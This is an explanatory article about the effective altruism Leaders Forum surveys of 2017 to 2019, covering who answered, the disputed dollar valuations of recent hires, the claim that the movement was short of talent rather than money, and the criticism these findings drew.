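# The EA Leaders Forum surveys of 2017–2019 and their critics

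## The forum and its three surveys

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who try to work out which uses of their money and careers do the most good, and act on the answer. Since 2016 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), one of the movement's central organisations, has held a closed annual meeting for a few dozen of its senior people, at first called the EA Leaders Forum. In 2017, 2018 and 2019 many of the guests, and some people who did not attend, filled in a questionnaire about which skills their organisations lacked and which causes they thought deserved the most resources. In 2017 and 2018 they also estimated the value of a recent hire in donations. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, published the results for those two years and used them in its recommendations. CEA published the 2019 results.

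Readers took three claims from the surveys: that a recent hire was worth hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars to an employer, that EA was shorter of talent than of money, and that its leaders put the long-term future ahead of global poverty and animal welfare. The figures behind these claims came from fewer than forty people a year. Critics objected to all three, citing the wording of the questions or the choice of respondents.

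### Why a careers organisation questioned employers

80,000 Hours began in Oxford in 2011. Its founders, Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill, were wondering what to do with their own careers and found, as 80,000 Hours tells it, that existing advice did not even try to say which jobs did the most good. The name is the length of a working life: 40 years of 50 weeks of 40 hours. In its early years the organisation put great weight on earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. From about 2015, according to the EA Forum's entry *80,000 Hours*, it turned towards direct work in research, advocacy and policy. (The EA Forum is the movement's online discussion board, a separate thing from the Leaders Forum.)

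Advice of this kind has to compare the value of someone's work with the value of donations. If someone could either join a charity or stay at a bank and donate $100,000 a year to the charity, the better choice depends on how much the charity would give up in donations to hire them rather than the next-best applicant. The charity is the obvious one to ask. Similarly, a student choosing between machine learning and operations work (budgets, offices, hiring processes) needs to know which skills employers fail to find.

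80,000 Hours first put such questions to 16 organisations in August 2016, a year before the earliest forum survey. It published the results the following March in *What skills are effective altruist organisations short of* (2017). Ten of the 16 were looking for generalist researchers, seven for web developers, seven for managers and six for operations staff. Twelve named the amount in donations that would have made up for not making their last hire. The average was $505,000 and the median $307,000, with a few very high answers pulling the average up. From this, 80,000 Hours drew a rule of thumb for people as skilled as these recent hires: earning to give was the better choice for anyone whose donations would come to over $500,000 in the time the job would have lasted.

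Eight days after publication, 80,000 Hours issued a correction because the question had not said whether the donation was a single sum or a yearly one. It replaced each figure with a range from a quarter of the original to the original itself, using four years as the average time that people in their late twenties stay in a job. The average became $126,000 to $505,000, and the median became $77,000 to $307,000.

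The same organisations also rated themselves on a scale from 1 (mainly short of talent) to 5 (mainly short of funding), and averaged 2.1. Yet their managers spent more of their time on fundraising (12%) than on hiring (9%), which is odd if they lacked people more than money. 80,000 Hours offered several explanations: the right candidates might not exist, the organisations might be putting too little effort into hiring, or they might be putting that effort into keeping the staff they had. It planned to repeat the survey in August 2017 and reword the question about the last hire.

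### The meeting

CEA invited about 100 people to the first Leaders Forum in 2016, and 62 came. That meeting had no theme. From 2017 CEA narrowed the forum to the state and direction of the movement, including community health, strategy and risks to EA's future, and cut the guest list to match. Attendance in 2017 was probably around 37, since the 22 people who answered a side questionnaire there made up roughly 60% of those present. The initial guest list for 2019 had 58 names. CEA's staff chose the guests, which later became a point of dispute.

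The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which hosted the forum, and 80,000 Hours, which ran the surveys, had long been connected. According to CEA's *Mistakes we've made*, CEA was a minor umbrella organisation until 2016, over projects that included 80,000 Hours. The two stayed within one legal group until April 2025, and staff of both answered the surveys every year.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) renamed the Leaders Forum the Coordination Forum in 2020. According to the EA Forum's entry *Meta Coordination Forum*, CEA did so to stress coordination over community leadership, and the forum took its present name, Meta Coordination Forum, in 2022. In EA usage, "meta" work builds the community or studies which causes to prioritise, rather than working on a cause directly. CEA now lists its failure to drop the word "leaders" sooner among its mistakes. The Centre for Effective Altruism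 (2023) wrote, when announcing a later forum, that it was "not a collective decision-making body" and that the 43 people then planning to attend would each make their own plans. The surveys have also continued. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, worked with CEA and 80,000 Hours to survey 25 attendees of the 2024 meeting.

### The surveys side by side

The main sources for the first two surveys are *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community* (2017) and *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018), both by 80,000 Hours.

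| | 2017 survey | 2018 survey | 2019 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date and place | August, mostly at the forum in Oakland, California; the rest by email | June, mostly at the forum in Oakland; the rest by email | Around 1 July, by email to invitees, mostly before the forum |
| Run by | 80,000 Hours | 80,000 Hours | CEA and 80,000 Hours |
| Published by | 80,000 Hours, November 2017 | 80,000 Hours, October 2018 | CEA, November 2019 |
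| Respondents | 38 | 37 | 33 |
| Did not respond | 6 | 18 | 23 |
| Response rate | 86% | 67% | 59% |
| Main questions | Skills needed; value of a recent hire; shortage of talent and of funding; value of money now against money later; cost-effectiveness of four donation funds | Mostly as in 2017, plus the value of people in jobs elsewhere, the urgency of hiring, and how respondents found EA | Skills needed; shortage of talent and of funding; share of resources for each cause; bottlenecks; problems and possible mistakes of the movement |

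The response rate fell each year, from 38 of 44 people in 2017 to 37 of 55 in 2018 and 33 of 56 in 2019. Some of the 38 in 2017 may have been second choices, because when someone did not answer, 80,000 Hours turned to the next most senior colleague.

Two of the respondent counts differ slightly from other published figures. 80,000 Hours gave a total of 38 respondents for 2017, but the organisations it listed account for only 36. It reported 37 respondents for 2018, but CEA used 38 when it compared the skills needed in 2019 with those of the year before. CEA's error did not affect the comparison, apart from rounding, because CEA first multiplied the 2018 figures by 33/38 to allow for the smaller 2019 sample, then rescaled them so that their total matched the 2019 total.

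Changes in the questions matter more. In 2017 and 2018, respondents compared the value of a donation to each of the four funds on EA Funds, a donation platform that CEA had launched in 2017. The funds covered the long-term future, the EA community, animal welfare and global development. In 2019, respondents instead divided the movement's resources among causes by percentage, so their answers are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. The published results for 2019 contain no question about the value of a hire, so the evidence for that claim comes only from 2017 and 2018. The scale for shortages also changed, from a single line between talent and funding in 2016 to separate ratings from 0 to 4 in 2017 and 2018, and then from 1 to 5 in 2019.

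At the end of the 2018 results, 80,000 Hours wrote that some of its questions had been less informative than it had hoped. It expected that the next year it would either ask entirely new questions or interview fewer people at length, until their views settled and it understood what they meant. The 2019 survey was still a questionnaire, but Ben West, a CEA employee, separately interviewed some of the respondents in more detail.

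### Who answered

80,000 Hours wanted at least one person from every organisation that had full-time staff and founders who identified strongly with EA. In 2017 it largely succeeded with 17 organisations, which gives an idea of how small the field was. The respondents came from these places:

| Organisation | Work | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Grantmaking foundation | 5 | 4 | 6 |
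| 80,000 Hours | Career advice | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Centre for Effective Altruism | Building the EA community | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Future of Humanity Institute | Oxford research on large-scale risks, including AI | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Global Priorities Institute | Oxford research on which causes matter most | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Research on the safety of advanced AI | 2 | 1 | 1 |
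| Center for Applied Rationality | Training in reasoning | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| GiveWell | Charity evaluation, mainly in global health | 2 | 1 | – |
| Animal Charity Evaluators | Charity evaluation for animals | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepMind | AI company | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AI Impacts | Research on the future of AI | 1 | 1 | – |
| OpenAI | AI company | – | 1 | – |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | Berkeley research on AI safety | – | 1 | – |
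| All others | Smaller groups, donors, independent researchers | 14 | 14 | 11 |

Open Philanthropy, a major funder of EA organisations now called Coefficient Giving, sent the most people every year. Together with 80,000 Hours, CEA and the Future of Humanity Institute, it accounted for 14 of the 38 respondents in 2017, 11 of 37 in 2018 and nearly half in 2019 (16 of 33). With samples this small, three or four people from one office could change a result.

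Seven respondents in 2017, seven in 2018 and six in 2019 worked at AI organisations, if the Future of Humanity Institute is counted as one despite its wider interests. 80,000 Hours called DeepMind "a slightly odd inclusion" in 2017 and explained that its respondent had recently left another organisation on the list. That year it also named the Center for Human-Compatible AI as a group outside the sample. The 2018 sample covered both the centre and OpenAI, after 80,000 Hours decided to include some community leaders who worked elsewhere.

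The word "leaders" describes the group only loosely. Six respondents could come from one organisation, and CEA said in 2019 that an organisation's appearance on the list did not mean its leader had replied. Most of the 2017 respondents were senior staff, but the sample also included three researchers without a post at an EA organisation and two major donors. Three of the 2019 respondents were donors or advisers who did not work at an EA organisation.

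### Quick answers and missing ones

Both publishers warned readers about the quality of the data. 80,000 Hours wrote that many people had probably answered the 2017 survey's hard questions quickly, so the results would often be "a gut reaction rather than deeply considered views", although some answers might reflect years of thought. As evidence, it noted that many respondents to one of the trickier questions gave 1/x instead of x, so that someone who meant "ten times as much" would have answered "a tenth", which is off by a factor of a hundred.

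Testing the questions beforehand did not remove the ambiguity. In 2018, some respondents answered a question about the benefits of a larger pool of applicants by considering only their own organisation, although 80,000 Hours had meant the world as a whole. A new question that year went worse. Respondents thought of their last good hire and said how many years they could wait and be equally happy to get two such people instead. The median answer was two years. If two people in two years are worth one person now, the value of a hire falls by a factor of √2 for each year of waiting, an annual discount rate of 41%. Three respondents said six months, which implies a rate of 300%. Some had evidently decided that their organisation had no use for a second person with the same skills, which was not the point of the question. 80,000 Hours cautioned strongly against using the results to make substantial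 career changes.

Some respondents skipped questions, which made the samples smaller still. One question in 2017 drew only 15 replies, in part because people without an employer in the movement could not say what their organisation would pay for staff. In 2018 the average question had 25 answers and the least answered had 18. In 2019 the numerical and multiple-choice questions averaged 30 answers. 80,000 Hours also calculated averages for 2017 that gave more weight to organisations with larger budgets. Skipped questions could have a large effect on these averages, since a GiveWell employee's answer counted for 10% of the total if a colleague also answered and 20% if not. 80,000 Hours dropped the weighting in 2018 because it had taken a great deal of time and made little difference.

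Most respondents in 2017 and 2018 wanted their answers anonymised before anyone else saw them, and 80,000 Hours released no individual responses. Readers could see how widely the answers to a given question varied, but could not connect one person's answers to each other or to an employer. They therefore could not check, for instance, whether the people who put the highest monetary value on a new colleague worked at the organisations with the most money.

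## The claim that a recent hire was worth millions in donations

In 2017 and 2018, 80,000 Hours asked respondents how much money their organisation would have to receive today to be indifferent to losing a typical recent senior hire for three years, and then asked the same about a typical recent junior hire. In 2017, respondents were asked to imagine the hire "not having been available for you or anyone to hire" for a further three years, which meant the person would arrive late. In 2018, they were asked to imagine the hire "having to stop working for you or anyone" for the next three years, which meant the person would leave in the middle of their work, arguably a worse loss. Typical senior roles in 2018 were director of operations, director of research and chief executive, and typical junior roles were research assistant, events organiser, administrator and web developer.

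| | Senior, 2017 | Senior, 2018 | Junior, 2017 | Junior, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 24 | 27 | 23 | 26 |
| 10th percentile | $500,000 | $380,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Median | $1.0m | $3.0m | $250,000 | $450,000 |
| Mean | $8.2m | $7.4m | $1.3m | $1.05m |
| 90th percentile | $19m | $20m | $1.0m | $3.21m |

Taken at face value, the 2018 medians come to $150,000 a year for a junior hire and $1m for a senior one. Few people can donate that much. 80,000 Hours concluded that if these organisations were among the best places to give, their recent hires were probably doing much more good in their jobs than they could by earning to give, unless they had outstanding earning ability.

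A few very high answers greatly raise the means. When 80,000 Hours first published the 2017 results, it gave means of $7.6m for senior hires and $1.2m for junior ones. The 2018 article gives $8.2m and $1.3m for the same year without explaining the difference, though the medians are unchanged. 80,000 Hours also reported that removing one outlier, which it had checked and found not to be an error, lowered the senior mean from $7.6m to $3.6m. With 24 answers, that implies one respondent wanted roughly $100m. The junior mean for 2017 is above the 90th percentile, so it is not a typical answer. The medians are a better guide, although high answers were not rare: in 2018, nine of the 27 people who priced a senior hire asked for $10m or more.

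80,000 Hours called the answers for the two years "very similar", although the senior median had tripled and the junior median had risen by 80%. Each year had about 25 answers, and the 90th percentile was some fifty times the 10th, so changes of this size could come from chance, different respondents or the new wording. The same noise makes it impossible to conclude that opinion was stable. 80,000 Hours also acknowledged that some respondents might have read the 2017 figures before answering, in which case the second survey was not an independent check on the first.

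### What Open Philanthropy should pay

The 2018 survey added a question about jobs outside the respondents' own organisations. Eighteen people said how much Open Philanthropy should be willing to pay at that time to add someone to the community who could get a particular job or had a particular background.

| Person added | 10th percentile | Median | Mean | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
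| AI strategy researcher at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Future of Humanity Institute | $190,000 | $1.43m | $3.95m | $10.0m |
| Senior security staffer working on AI in the US government | $450,000 | $2.5m | $11.83m | $21.5m |
| AI technical safety researcher at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI | $350,000 | $2.5m | $3.29m | $8.2m |
| Policy researcher on catastrophic biological risks at Johns Hopkins | $250,000 | $950,000 | $1.6m | $3.8m |
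| Capable graduate with good Chinese and two years in China, about to study public policy | $70,000 | $1.0m | $2.13m | $5.9m |

80,000 Hours expected these figures to be higher than those for recent hires, because the new person would bring a whole career, not just three years of work. Yet every median is below the $3.0m for three years of a typical senior hire. Respondents' impatience may explain part of this. At the 41% annual discount rate that their answers implied elsewhere in the survey, the first three years of a fifty-year career account for nearly two-thirds of its value.

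The larger difficulty is that respondents had to guess what Open Philanthropy would otherwise do with the money. Some may have assumed it would cut that year's grants to EA and long-term future work. Others may have been thinking of its "last dollar", which might go to global health thirty years later. Two people who agreed about the value of an AI safety researcher could therefore name very different sums, because the one who thought less of the grants Open Philanthropy would give up would name a higher figure. 80,000 Hours still took the answers to mean that recruiting such people was worth a lot of money to a donor with similar aims.

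### The hire already made and the hire still to come

Readers on the EA Forum soon asked why organisations that valued their staff so highly hired so few people and turned away applicants who looked qualified. 80,000 Hours replied on 12 October 2018, three days after announcing the results. Its reply, *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value* by 80000_Hours (2018), put the number of hires over the past year at 30 to 50 and listed reasons for hiring slowly. It attributed most of the organisations' problems to growth. Each had fewer than 30 staff and could train only a limited number of newcomers at once, and one disgruntled recruit could undo the work of several good ones.

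The most important point in the reply was that respondents had answered a question about *ex post* value, meaning the value of someone their organisation had already found, trained and come to trust. A job seeker or donor needs the *ex ante* value, which is what an organisation can expect from its next hire before it knows how the search will go. Suppose a charity hires two people, and one turns out to be worth $1m while the other leaves within months, having cost more than they produced. A survey covering only the person who stayed would give a value of $1m, but the average over both hires is less than $500,000, even before subtracting the time managers spent on the search. 80,000 Hours had warned in 2017 that the figures overestimated the value of an additional hire, but the warning came near the end of a list of signs that a reader might be well placed to take such a job.

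Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, who had written the question, explained the choice in the comments. Wiblin had thought that people could judge a past hire's value today more reliably than they could remember what they had expected at the time. If asked for their earlier expectations, they might have given their current opinion instead, and the answer would only have appeared to be *ex ante*. Wiblin also thought a typical future hire would be hard to value because nobody knows how well the next search will go. Wiblin wrote that the framing was, in retrospect, "probably a mistake", because the two values differed much more than most readers understood.

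Alex Gordon-Brown, who described a decade of donating in *10 years of earning to give* (2023), thought this did not go far enough. 80000_Hours had written that the numbers were most relevant to someone deciding whether to accept a job offer or, for example, earn to give. Gordon-Brown replied that this person also needed the *ex ante* figure. When an employer makes an offer, it has paid only to evaluate the candidate, which in Gordon-Brown's experience of recruiting outside EA costs far less than training someone and building trust. Every reason hiring was expensive was also a reason for the candidate to donate instead.

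Wiblin guessed that about half the costs had already been incurred by the time an employer made an offer. He added that donations lead to the same costs if a charity spends them on new staff. Gordon-Brown expected extra money to go to things like higher salaries, advertising or grants to others rather than new staff, because the organisations in question were already growing about as fast as they could manage. 80,000 Hours did add a sentence to its post saying that the numbers would be too high even for someone with an offer.

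### How much to subtract

Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours tried to work out how far off the figures were. Imagine a new hire who could raise $1m, but who would take up management time that could otherwise have raised $800,000 and would draw a salary of $100,000. An employer who lost this person should want only $100,000 in compensation:

$1,000,000 − $800,000 − $100,000 = $100,000

Todd expected that most respondents had tried to subtract these costs, even if they had estimated them badly. That left only the cost of finding the person, which Todd put at one month of senior staff time. He valued a senior month at five junior months. Subtracting five months from the 36 in the survey question reduces the value of a junior hire by 5/36, or about 14%. The 2018 junior median would fall from $450,000 to about $390,000.

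Gordon-Brown doubted that respondents had subtracted the value of the senior staff time that a hire uses. In his experience, leaders of EA organisations gave inflated numbers, and added caveats or backed down only when he pressed them hard. He gave the example of a new hire who would generate $1m, but whose managers could generate $950,000 by using the same time to improve the organisation in some other way. The hire then adds $50,000, and the applicant may have given up more than that in donations to take the job. Todd objected that if one counts every forgone opportunity, all actions except the very best have a value of zero or less. Gordon-Brown replied that he was counting only what senior staff could otherwise do with their time.

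This disagreement could change the estimates by much more than 14%. In Todd's own example, a respondent who forgot about salary and management time would have answered $1m instead of $100,000. The write-up of the 2018 survey supports Gordon-Brown, because 80,000 Hours admitted there that it had not got respondents to consider the opportunity cost of their employees' time, and that the numbers were therefore higher than funders should be willing to pay. Todd's estimate also ignores the chance that a new hire fails, which 80,000 Hours had just called "a good chance".

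### What happens to the person who is turned down

Someone hiring for Rethink Priorities started a separate exchange under the announcement of the results, *Survey of EA org leaders* by 80000_Hours (2018), by commenting that they felt no need to give up hundreds of thousands of dollars for a good recruit. Gordon-Brown replied on 24 October that a single employer and the movement as a whole could reasonably put different values on the same applicant.

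Suppose that A and B apply for one post. After all costs, A would produce $500,000 of value a year and B would produce $400,000. If A never applies, the charity hires B and loses only $100,000. What the world loses depends on B's alternative:

A's contribution = $500,000 − $400,000 + the value of what B does when turned down

If B does nothing useful, A contributes $100,000. If B keeps an ordinary job and donates $50,000, A contributes $150,000. If B finds another post and produces $400,000 there, A contributes the full $500,000. If A could instead donate $200,000 a year, A should therefore take the job only if B's alternative is worth more than $100,000.

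According to Gordon-Brown, EA organisations usually assumed that B would find something almost as valuable to do. He had once found this credible, but now thought it more likely than not that B would be out of work for a long time or would stay in an ordinary job and donate far less than the sums in the survey. He pointed to the number of good applicants who could not get junior posts, and admitted that he was judging their quality from private information. If he was right, one more strong candidate for a junior post was worth little more than the difference between A and B.

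The survey answers cannot settle the matter because nobody knows whether respondents imagined a replacement. An employer would have asked for $100,000 to go a year without A if they assumed B would take over, but $500,000 if they assumed the job would stay vacant.

### The recap of May 2019

Seven months later, 80,000 Hours returned to the figures in *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?*, a set of rough notes with four possible explanations, which can all be true at once.

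One explanation is that the respondents were wrong, which 80,000 Hours considered "pretty likely". Losing a colleague is much easier to picture than all the ways an organisation would adapt, or everything it could do with the money. Respondents might also have been overconfident about their own teams. Some errors would have made their estimates too low, since a manager may hesitate to name a figure that could put off donors, or forget that a junior hire can later manage others.

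Another explanation is that people differ greatly in how much they add. 80,000 Hours gave the example of three candidates who would produce $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 a year, each of whom needs $100,000 of a manager's time. After subtracting that cost, they add $50,000, $10,000 and nothing. The best candidate produces only 36% more than the runner-up but is worth five times as much to the employer. An organisation with a few such people would be right to pay a lot to keep them, but its answer would not show how much an average applicant is worth.

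Easy fundraising would also produce high answers. An organisation that can raise all the money it knows how to use has little reason to want another million, so it would ask for a huge sum to give up a useful member of staff. Its answer would then reflect how little it values extra money, and a donor could give to someone else. Respondents could have allowed for this by imagining that they passed the money on to other groups, but 80,000 Hours was not sure that they had.

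Finally, an employer who keeps a recent hire avoids the cost of finding another. If a search takes a month of senior staff time worth $100,000, a figure 80,000 Hours used purely as an illustration, everyone who has come through the process is worth $100,000 more than an equally good outsider. That is 22% of the 2018 junior median, compared with Todd's figure of 14%. Choosing well also takes time. When Open Philanthropy recruited research analysts in 2018, it usually could not tell who would be a good fit until about two months into an in-person trial.

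80,000 Hours did not know how much each explanation contributed, but it still thought very high values were possible. GiveWell had about 25 employees and moved around $100m a year to the charities it recommended, or $4m per employee, so someone who improved those recommendations by a few percent might well be worth millions. 80,000 Hours still took the survey as evidence that leaders *believed* their recent hires were very valuable, plausibly more valuable than a six-figure annual donation to the same organisation. It also still thought that some of these jobs did a great deal of good, though mainly for reasons other than the survey.

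80,000 Hours gave up the idea that job seekers, funders or employers should use the precise numbers. It said they had some relevance for recent hires who were thinking of leaving to earn to give to their old employer, and less for people choosing between working at an organisation and donating to it. Even these people, it said, should consider giving to a project that was shorter of cash. This was a considerable retreat from 2017, when it had told readers that the results suggested "huge value" in finding out whether they might fit such a job. In 2019 it still encouraged them to find out, but no longer relied on the dollar figures.

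### A genie or a pay scale

The recap ended with a draft of a better question. A genie offers a manager who is about to hire someone a choice between a new applicant and a sum of money. The applicant is better than the next-best candidate by as much as the last hire seemed to be during selection, and the money goes to whichever people or organisations the manager nominates. The manager names the sum that would make the two offers equally good. This would fix several of the old question's faults. It values a hire before the employer has tested them, takes the runner-up into account, and lets the money go wherever it does the most good. It also compares two gains, whereas the old question compared losing a person with gaining money, and people may not weigh losses and gains alike. But the new question is very complicated, and 80,000 Hours noted that this could itself make the answers less reliable.

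80000_Hours (2019) posted the recap on the EA Forum under the same title. There, Jon Behar of The Life You Can Save, a charity that promotes giving to fight global poverty, advised against any question involving genies and wanted 80,000 Hours to stop valuing hires altogether. He argued that no employer ever has to make such a trade, and after all the effort spent interpreting the answers, he could not see who would act differently because of them. Another commenter, SoerenMind, had found one more ambiguity in the old wording. Someone who could not work for *anyone* for three years might also lose much of their later career, so a respondent might have priced far more than three years of work.

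Behar proposed asking organisations how hard they found it to fill roles, on a scale from 1 to 5, and how their pay compared with what staff could earn in the open market, at other nonprofits and at other EA organisations. They would also say whether they planned to offer new staff more than existing staff in similar roles, and whether higher salaries, more recruiting or more publicity would help fill their gaps. To learn about the shortage of money, Behar would have asked organisations how much they hoped to raise over one, three and five years and how difficult their last fundraising round had been.

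Employers already know most of these things and make real decisions about pay, so their answers would have been easier to trust and compare. But they would not have replaced the old question, because a charity can pay someone less than $100,000 a year for work it values at many times that amount. Its pay scale would help an applicant see how hard it competes for staff, but would not help them decide whether to take the job or stay at the bank and donate.

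## The claim that effective altruism was short of talent

The claim that EA lacked people more than money goes back to 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps*, published in 2015, the year before the first survey. The movement had grown up around the question of how to give money well, and many members still thought of doing good mainly as donating. 80,000 Hours called this one of the community's more serious mistakes. It thought too many people were earning to give and too few were learning the skills for direct work.

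It defined a cause as short of a type of talent if one more paid worker with that talent would bring much more progress than a donation equal to their salary. For example, a field is short of researchers if one earning $80,000 a year would advance it far more than another $80,000 in grants. Employers cannot always fix such a shortage by paying more, since the skills may take years to learn. Research is also hard to supervise, so funders look for people who share their goals, and may run out of such people before they run out of money.

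An EA Forum post had argued that 50–80% of members should earn to give in the long run, mainly because the Against Malaria Foundation needs only a couple of staff but can absorb millions of dollars. 80,000 Hours replied that GiveWell had recommended the charity because it could use so much money. GiveWell itself had money but lacked staff, it said, and applying the same reasoning there would suggest that most people should do direct work.

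The evidence in 2015 came largely from conversations. 80,000 Hours had asked four professors of biomedical research how much annual funding they would give up for an especially good researcher. The lowest answer was around £100,000, and two were in the millions. 80,000 Hours did not apply the claim to cash transfers to the very poor or to campaigns against factory farming, where charities had plenty of volunteers but could not afford to hire them. In other areas it expected the shortage of people to grow, because Open Philanthropy might eventually give away $8 billion and nothing comparable was about to increase the number of people doing direct work. To measure the shortage, it suggested asking leaders how they would trade funding against hires, which the surveys later did.

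### What respondents said they lacked

In 2017, respondents rated their organisations 2.5 out of 4 for lack of talent and 1.2 for lack of funding, according to 80,000 Hours. In 2018 the scores were 2.8 and 1.5. (The 2018 article gives 2.6 and 1.1 for 2017, without explaining the change.) Both shortages had grown slightly. The 90th percentile for funding was 3 in both years, so some organisations were quite short of money. 80,000 Hours noted that many organisations reported no severe shortage of talent or money, and suggested that they were already the right size, or lacked something else, such as ideas or managers.

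The scores hardly changed in 2019, although the wording did. The new wording asked respondents to give talent the lowest score if they could hire many outstanding candidates given the money or the capacity to absorb them. An organisation with excellent applicants and nobody to manage them should therefore have answered 1 out of 5. Either most respondents still found good candidates scarce, or they did not read the scale closely. When respondents described other constraints in their own words, they most often mentioned lacking the capacity to manage and train new staff. One wrote that training held their organisation back "much more than the availability of good candidates".

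In 2017, 80,000 Hours also asked how much more good each organisation would do over three years if its funding doubled, and how much more if its pool of applicants, adjusted for quality, doubled. The median answers from 18 respondents were 28% for funding and 40% for applicants. In its summary, 80,000 Hours reported averages weighted by budget, which widened the gap to 28% against 49%. It admitted that respondents might have interpreted a doubled pool in different ways. The answers also don't show which doubling would be easier to achieve, which matters to anyone choosing between recruiting and fundraising.

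Respondents in 2017 and 2018 said the movement lost potential contributors mainly at the step from moderate involvement to full dedication, and secondly at the step of helping dedicated people achieve more. They did not think the answer to the talent shortage was to tell more people about EA. 80,000 Hours agreed, and redirected its own material from newcomers to people already involved. In 2018 it separately questioned nine staff of animal and poverty charities, who placed the main obstacle earlier, in catching people's interest and getting them to take a first step.

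### The rise and fall of operations

Each year, respondents also chose from a list the skills their own organisation and EA as a whole needed more of. The table shows the two sets of answers added together. A dash means the option was not on that year's list.

| Skill | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Good calibration, wide knowledge and ability to work out what's important | 41 | – |
| Management | 33 | 37 |
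| Generalist researchers | 33 | 33 |
| Government and policy experts | 29 | 30 |
| Operations | 23 | 41 |
| Machine learning and technical AI expertise | 23 | 30 |
| Movement building and public figures | 22 | 13 |
| Working out what matters most and setting priorities | – | 25 |
| Founder and entrepreneurial skills | – | 23 |
| Forecasting | – | 12 |
| Broad general knowledge | – | 9 |

Most of the list was stable. Government and policy experts were the most wanted group for EA as a whole in 2018, with 23 mentions, but only seven respondents wanted more of them at their own organisation. Julia Wise of CEA said that EA organisations did not want to hire such people and would rather see them in government. A high score could therefore reflect a need that none of the surveyed employers had a vacancy for.

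Operations rose from the middle of the list to the top in ten months. It came first partly because the options had changed. The top skill from 2017 was no longer listed, and the three options closest to it (priorities, forecasting and general knowledge) received 46 mentions between them, though one person could choose all three. The new options do not explain why operations gained 18 mentions. Respondents chose more skills overall in 2018 (361, up from 312), but a proportional increase would have brought operations only to about 27 mentions. The number of respondents who wanted more operations staff for their own organisation doubled, from 10 to 20.

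80,000 Hours had meanwhile been promoting operations jobs. In November 2017 it called the work unglamorous, undervalued and therefore especially high-impact. In March 2018, three months before the next survey, it published an article calling operations management one of the biggest bottlenecks in EA. It later said the survey result was consistent with that article, though many respondents had probably read the article and three worked at 80,000 Hours. But concern about a shortage predated the article, since one respondent had written in 2017, "We desperately need top-notch operations people."

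In 2019, operations received 16 fewer mentions and fell to sixth, close to its 2017 total. CEA thought the movement might have begun to close the gap. A commenter had said much the same in October 2018, crediting 80,000 Hours and CEA with steering people into these jobs. But Rethink Charity, a group that studies and supports the EA community, noted in its analysis of the 2019 results that operations was still the second most common need at respondents' own organisations. Respondents had mostly stopped believing that *other* organisations had the problem. The 2018 peak therefore probably reflected both a real need for staff and an exaggerated idea of other organisations' needs, which 80,000 Hours had encouraged.

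The label "operations" was also vague. ColinBested, a forum user, pointed out that it could mean finance, recruitment, events, office management or work as an executive assistant, and asked for separate options. Evjen, the director of EA Norway, wrote that its members were eager to fill the gaps but still unsure what those gaps were.

### Too many applicants

Plenty of people wanted these jobs. The EA Survey is open to anyone who identifies, however loosely, with effective altruism. In the 2019 round, Rethink Charity counted 207 people who worked at an EA organisation and 607 who had never done so but had applied or planned to. Asked what kept them from getting more involved, 23% of respondents said it was too hard to get an EA job. Of the 1,206 who listed their skills, 38% had at least three years of work or graduate study in one of the areas the leaders most wanted. This makes a general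 lack of talent hard to believe, although it doesn't show that these people were good enough for the jobs.

Some employers agreed. When 80,000 Hours announced the 2018 results, Peter Hurford of Rethink Priorities commented that the organisation had no trouble finding junior staff and was turning down strong senior applicants. It was short of money and managers, and wary of growing too fast. Hurford wondered whether Rethink Priorities was less picky than others, attracted better applicants or misjudged them. Jon Behar reported the same experience at The Life You Can Save, where money was "overwhelmingly the constraining factor". Neither organisation focused on the long-term future, which may partly explain why their experience differed from the survey results.

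Denise Melchin was more worried about the applicants. EA organisations offered only a few dozen jobs a year, and the community was growing faster than that number. People who had taken the talk of talent constraints seriously and set their hearts on such a job were finding they had little chance, however able they were. 80,000 Hours replied that the question about EA as a whole concerned the best jobs anywhere in the world, and that respondents must have understood this, since they ranked policy experts first.

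Gregory Lewis suggested that "talent" covered two kinds of job. For senior posts, such as leading a research group, organisations would take almost anyone good enough, but very few people were. Such recruits also needed little supervision. There were more good candidates than junior posts, because each junior recruit needed a manager's time and no manager could train dozens at once. Lewis imagined Alice, a 23-year-old management consultant who reads that EA organisations need good people, gives up a promising career and spends a long time on failed applications. He wanted organisations to describe exactly what kind of people they could not find and to publish the number of applicants for each junior post.

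Another commenter argued that the organisations lacked the capacity to put new people to work, not talent. An organisation short of funding can use more money as soon as it arrives, but these organisations said they were short of talent and could not use the talent on offer. A respondent to the 2017 survey had similarly said that enough people could learn the work, but that organisations first had to train them and come to trust them.

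This objection is correct about junior staff, but other skills may still have been scarce. If an organisation cannot take on more researchers because it has nobody to supervise them, it is short of supervisors. Management came second in the 2018 ranking, with 37 mentions. A shortage of experienced managers would explain both the high scores for lack of talent and the rejected applicants.

80,000 Hours still wanted more people to consider applying. Melchin objected that a larger pool would have to improve the best hire by enough to make up for the other applicants' wasted time and discouragement. Replying under its follow-up post, 80,000 Hours conceded that there was a trade-off but said it was unsure where the balance lay. It said it had met people who never applied because they expected too much competition, and who did very well once an employer found them.

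### Nine misconceptions

In November 2018, a month after these exchanges, 80,000 Hours published *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'*, a list of nine misconceptions for which it accepted part of the blame. The main one was that a field could be short of talent in general. Work on AI, for instance, needed machine learning researchers who understood safety, and operations staff who could run a small nonprofit and knew the issues. The more specific the requirements, the harder a post is to fill, so a talent gap may be a sign that most people cannot easily help. The 2015 definition had referred to a particular type of talent, X, but the slogan omitted the X.

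80,000 Hours also clarified that an organisation can be short of both people and money, or of neither. Global health needed money far more than work on global catastrophes did. A shortage of people also does not make jobs easy to get. If employers normally accept 1–10% of applicants, one that is three times as keen to hire will accept 3–30% and still reject most of them.

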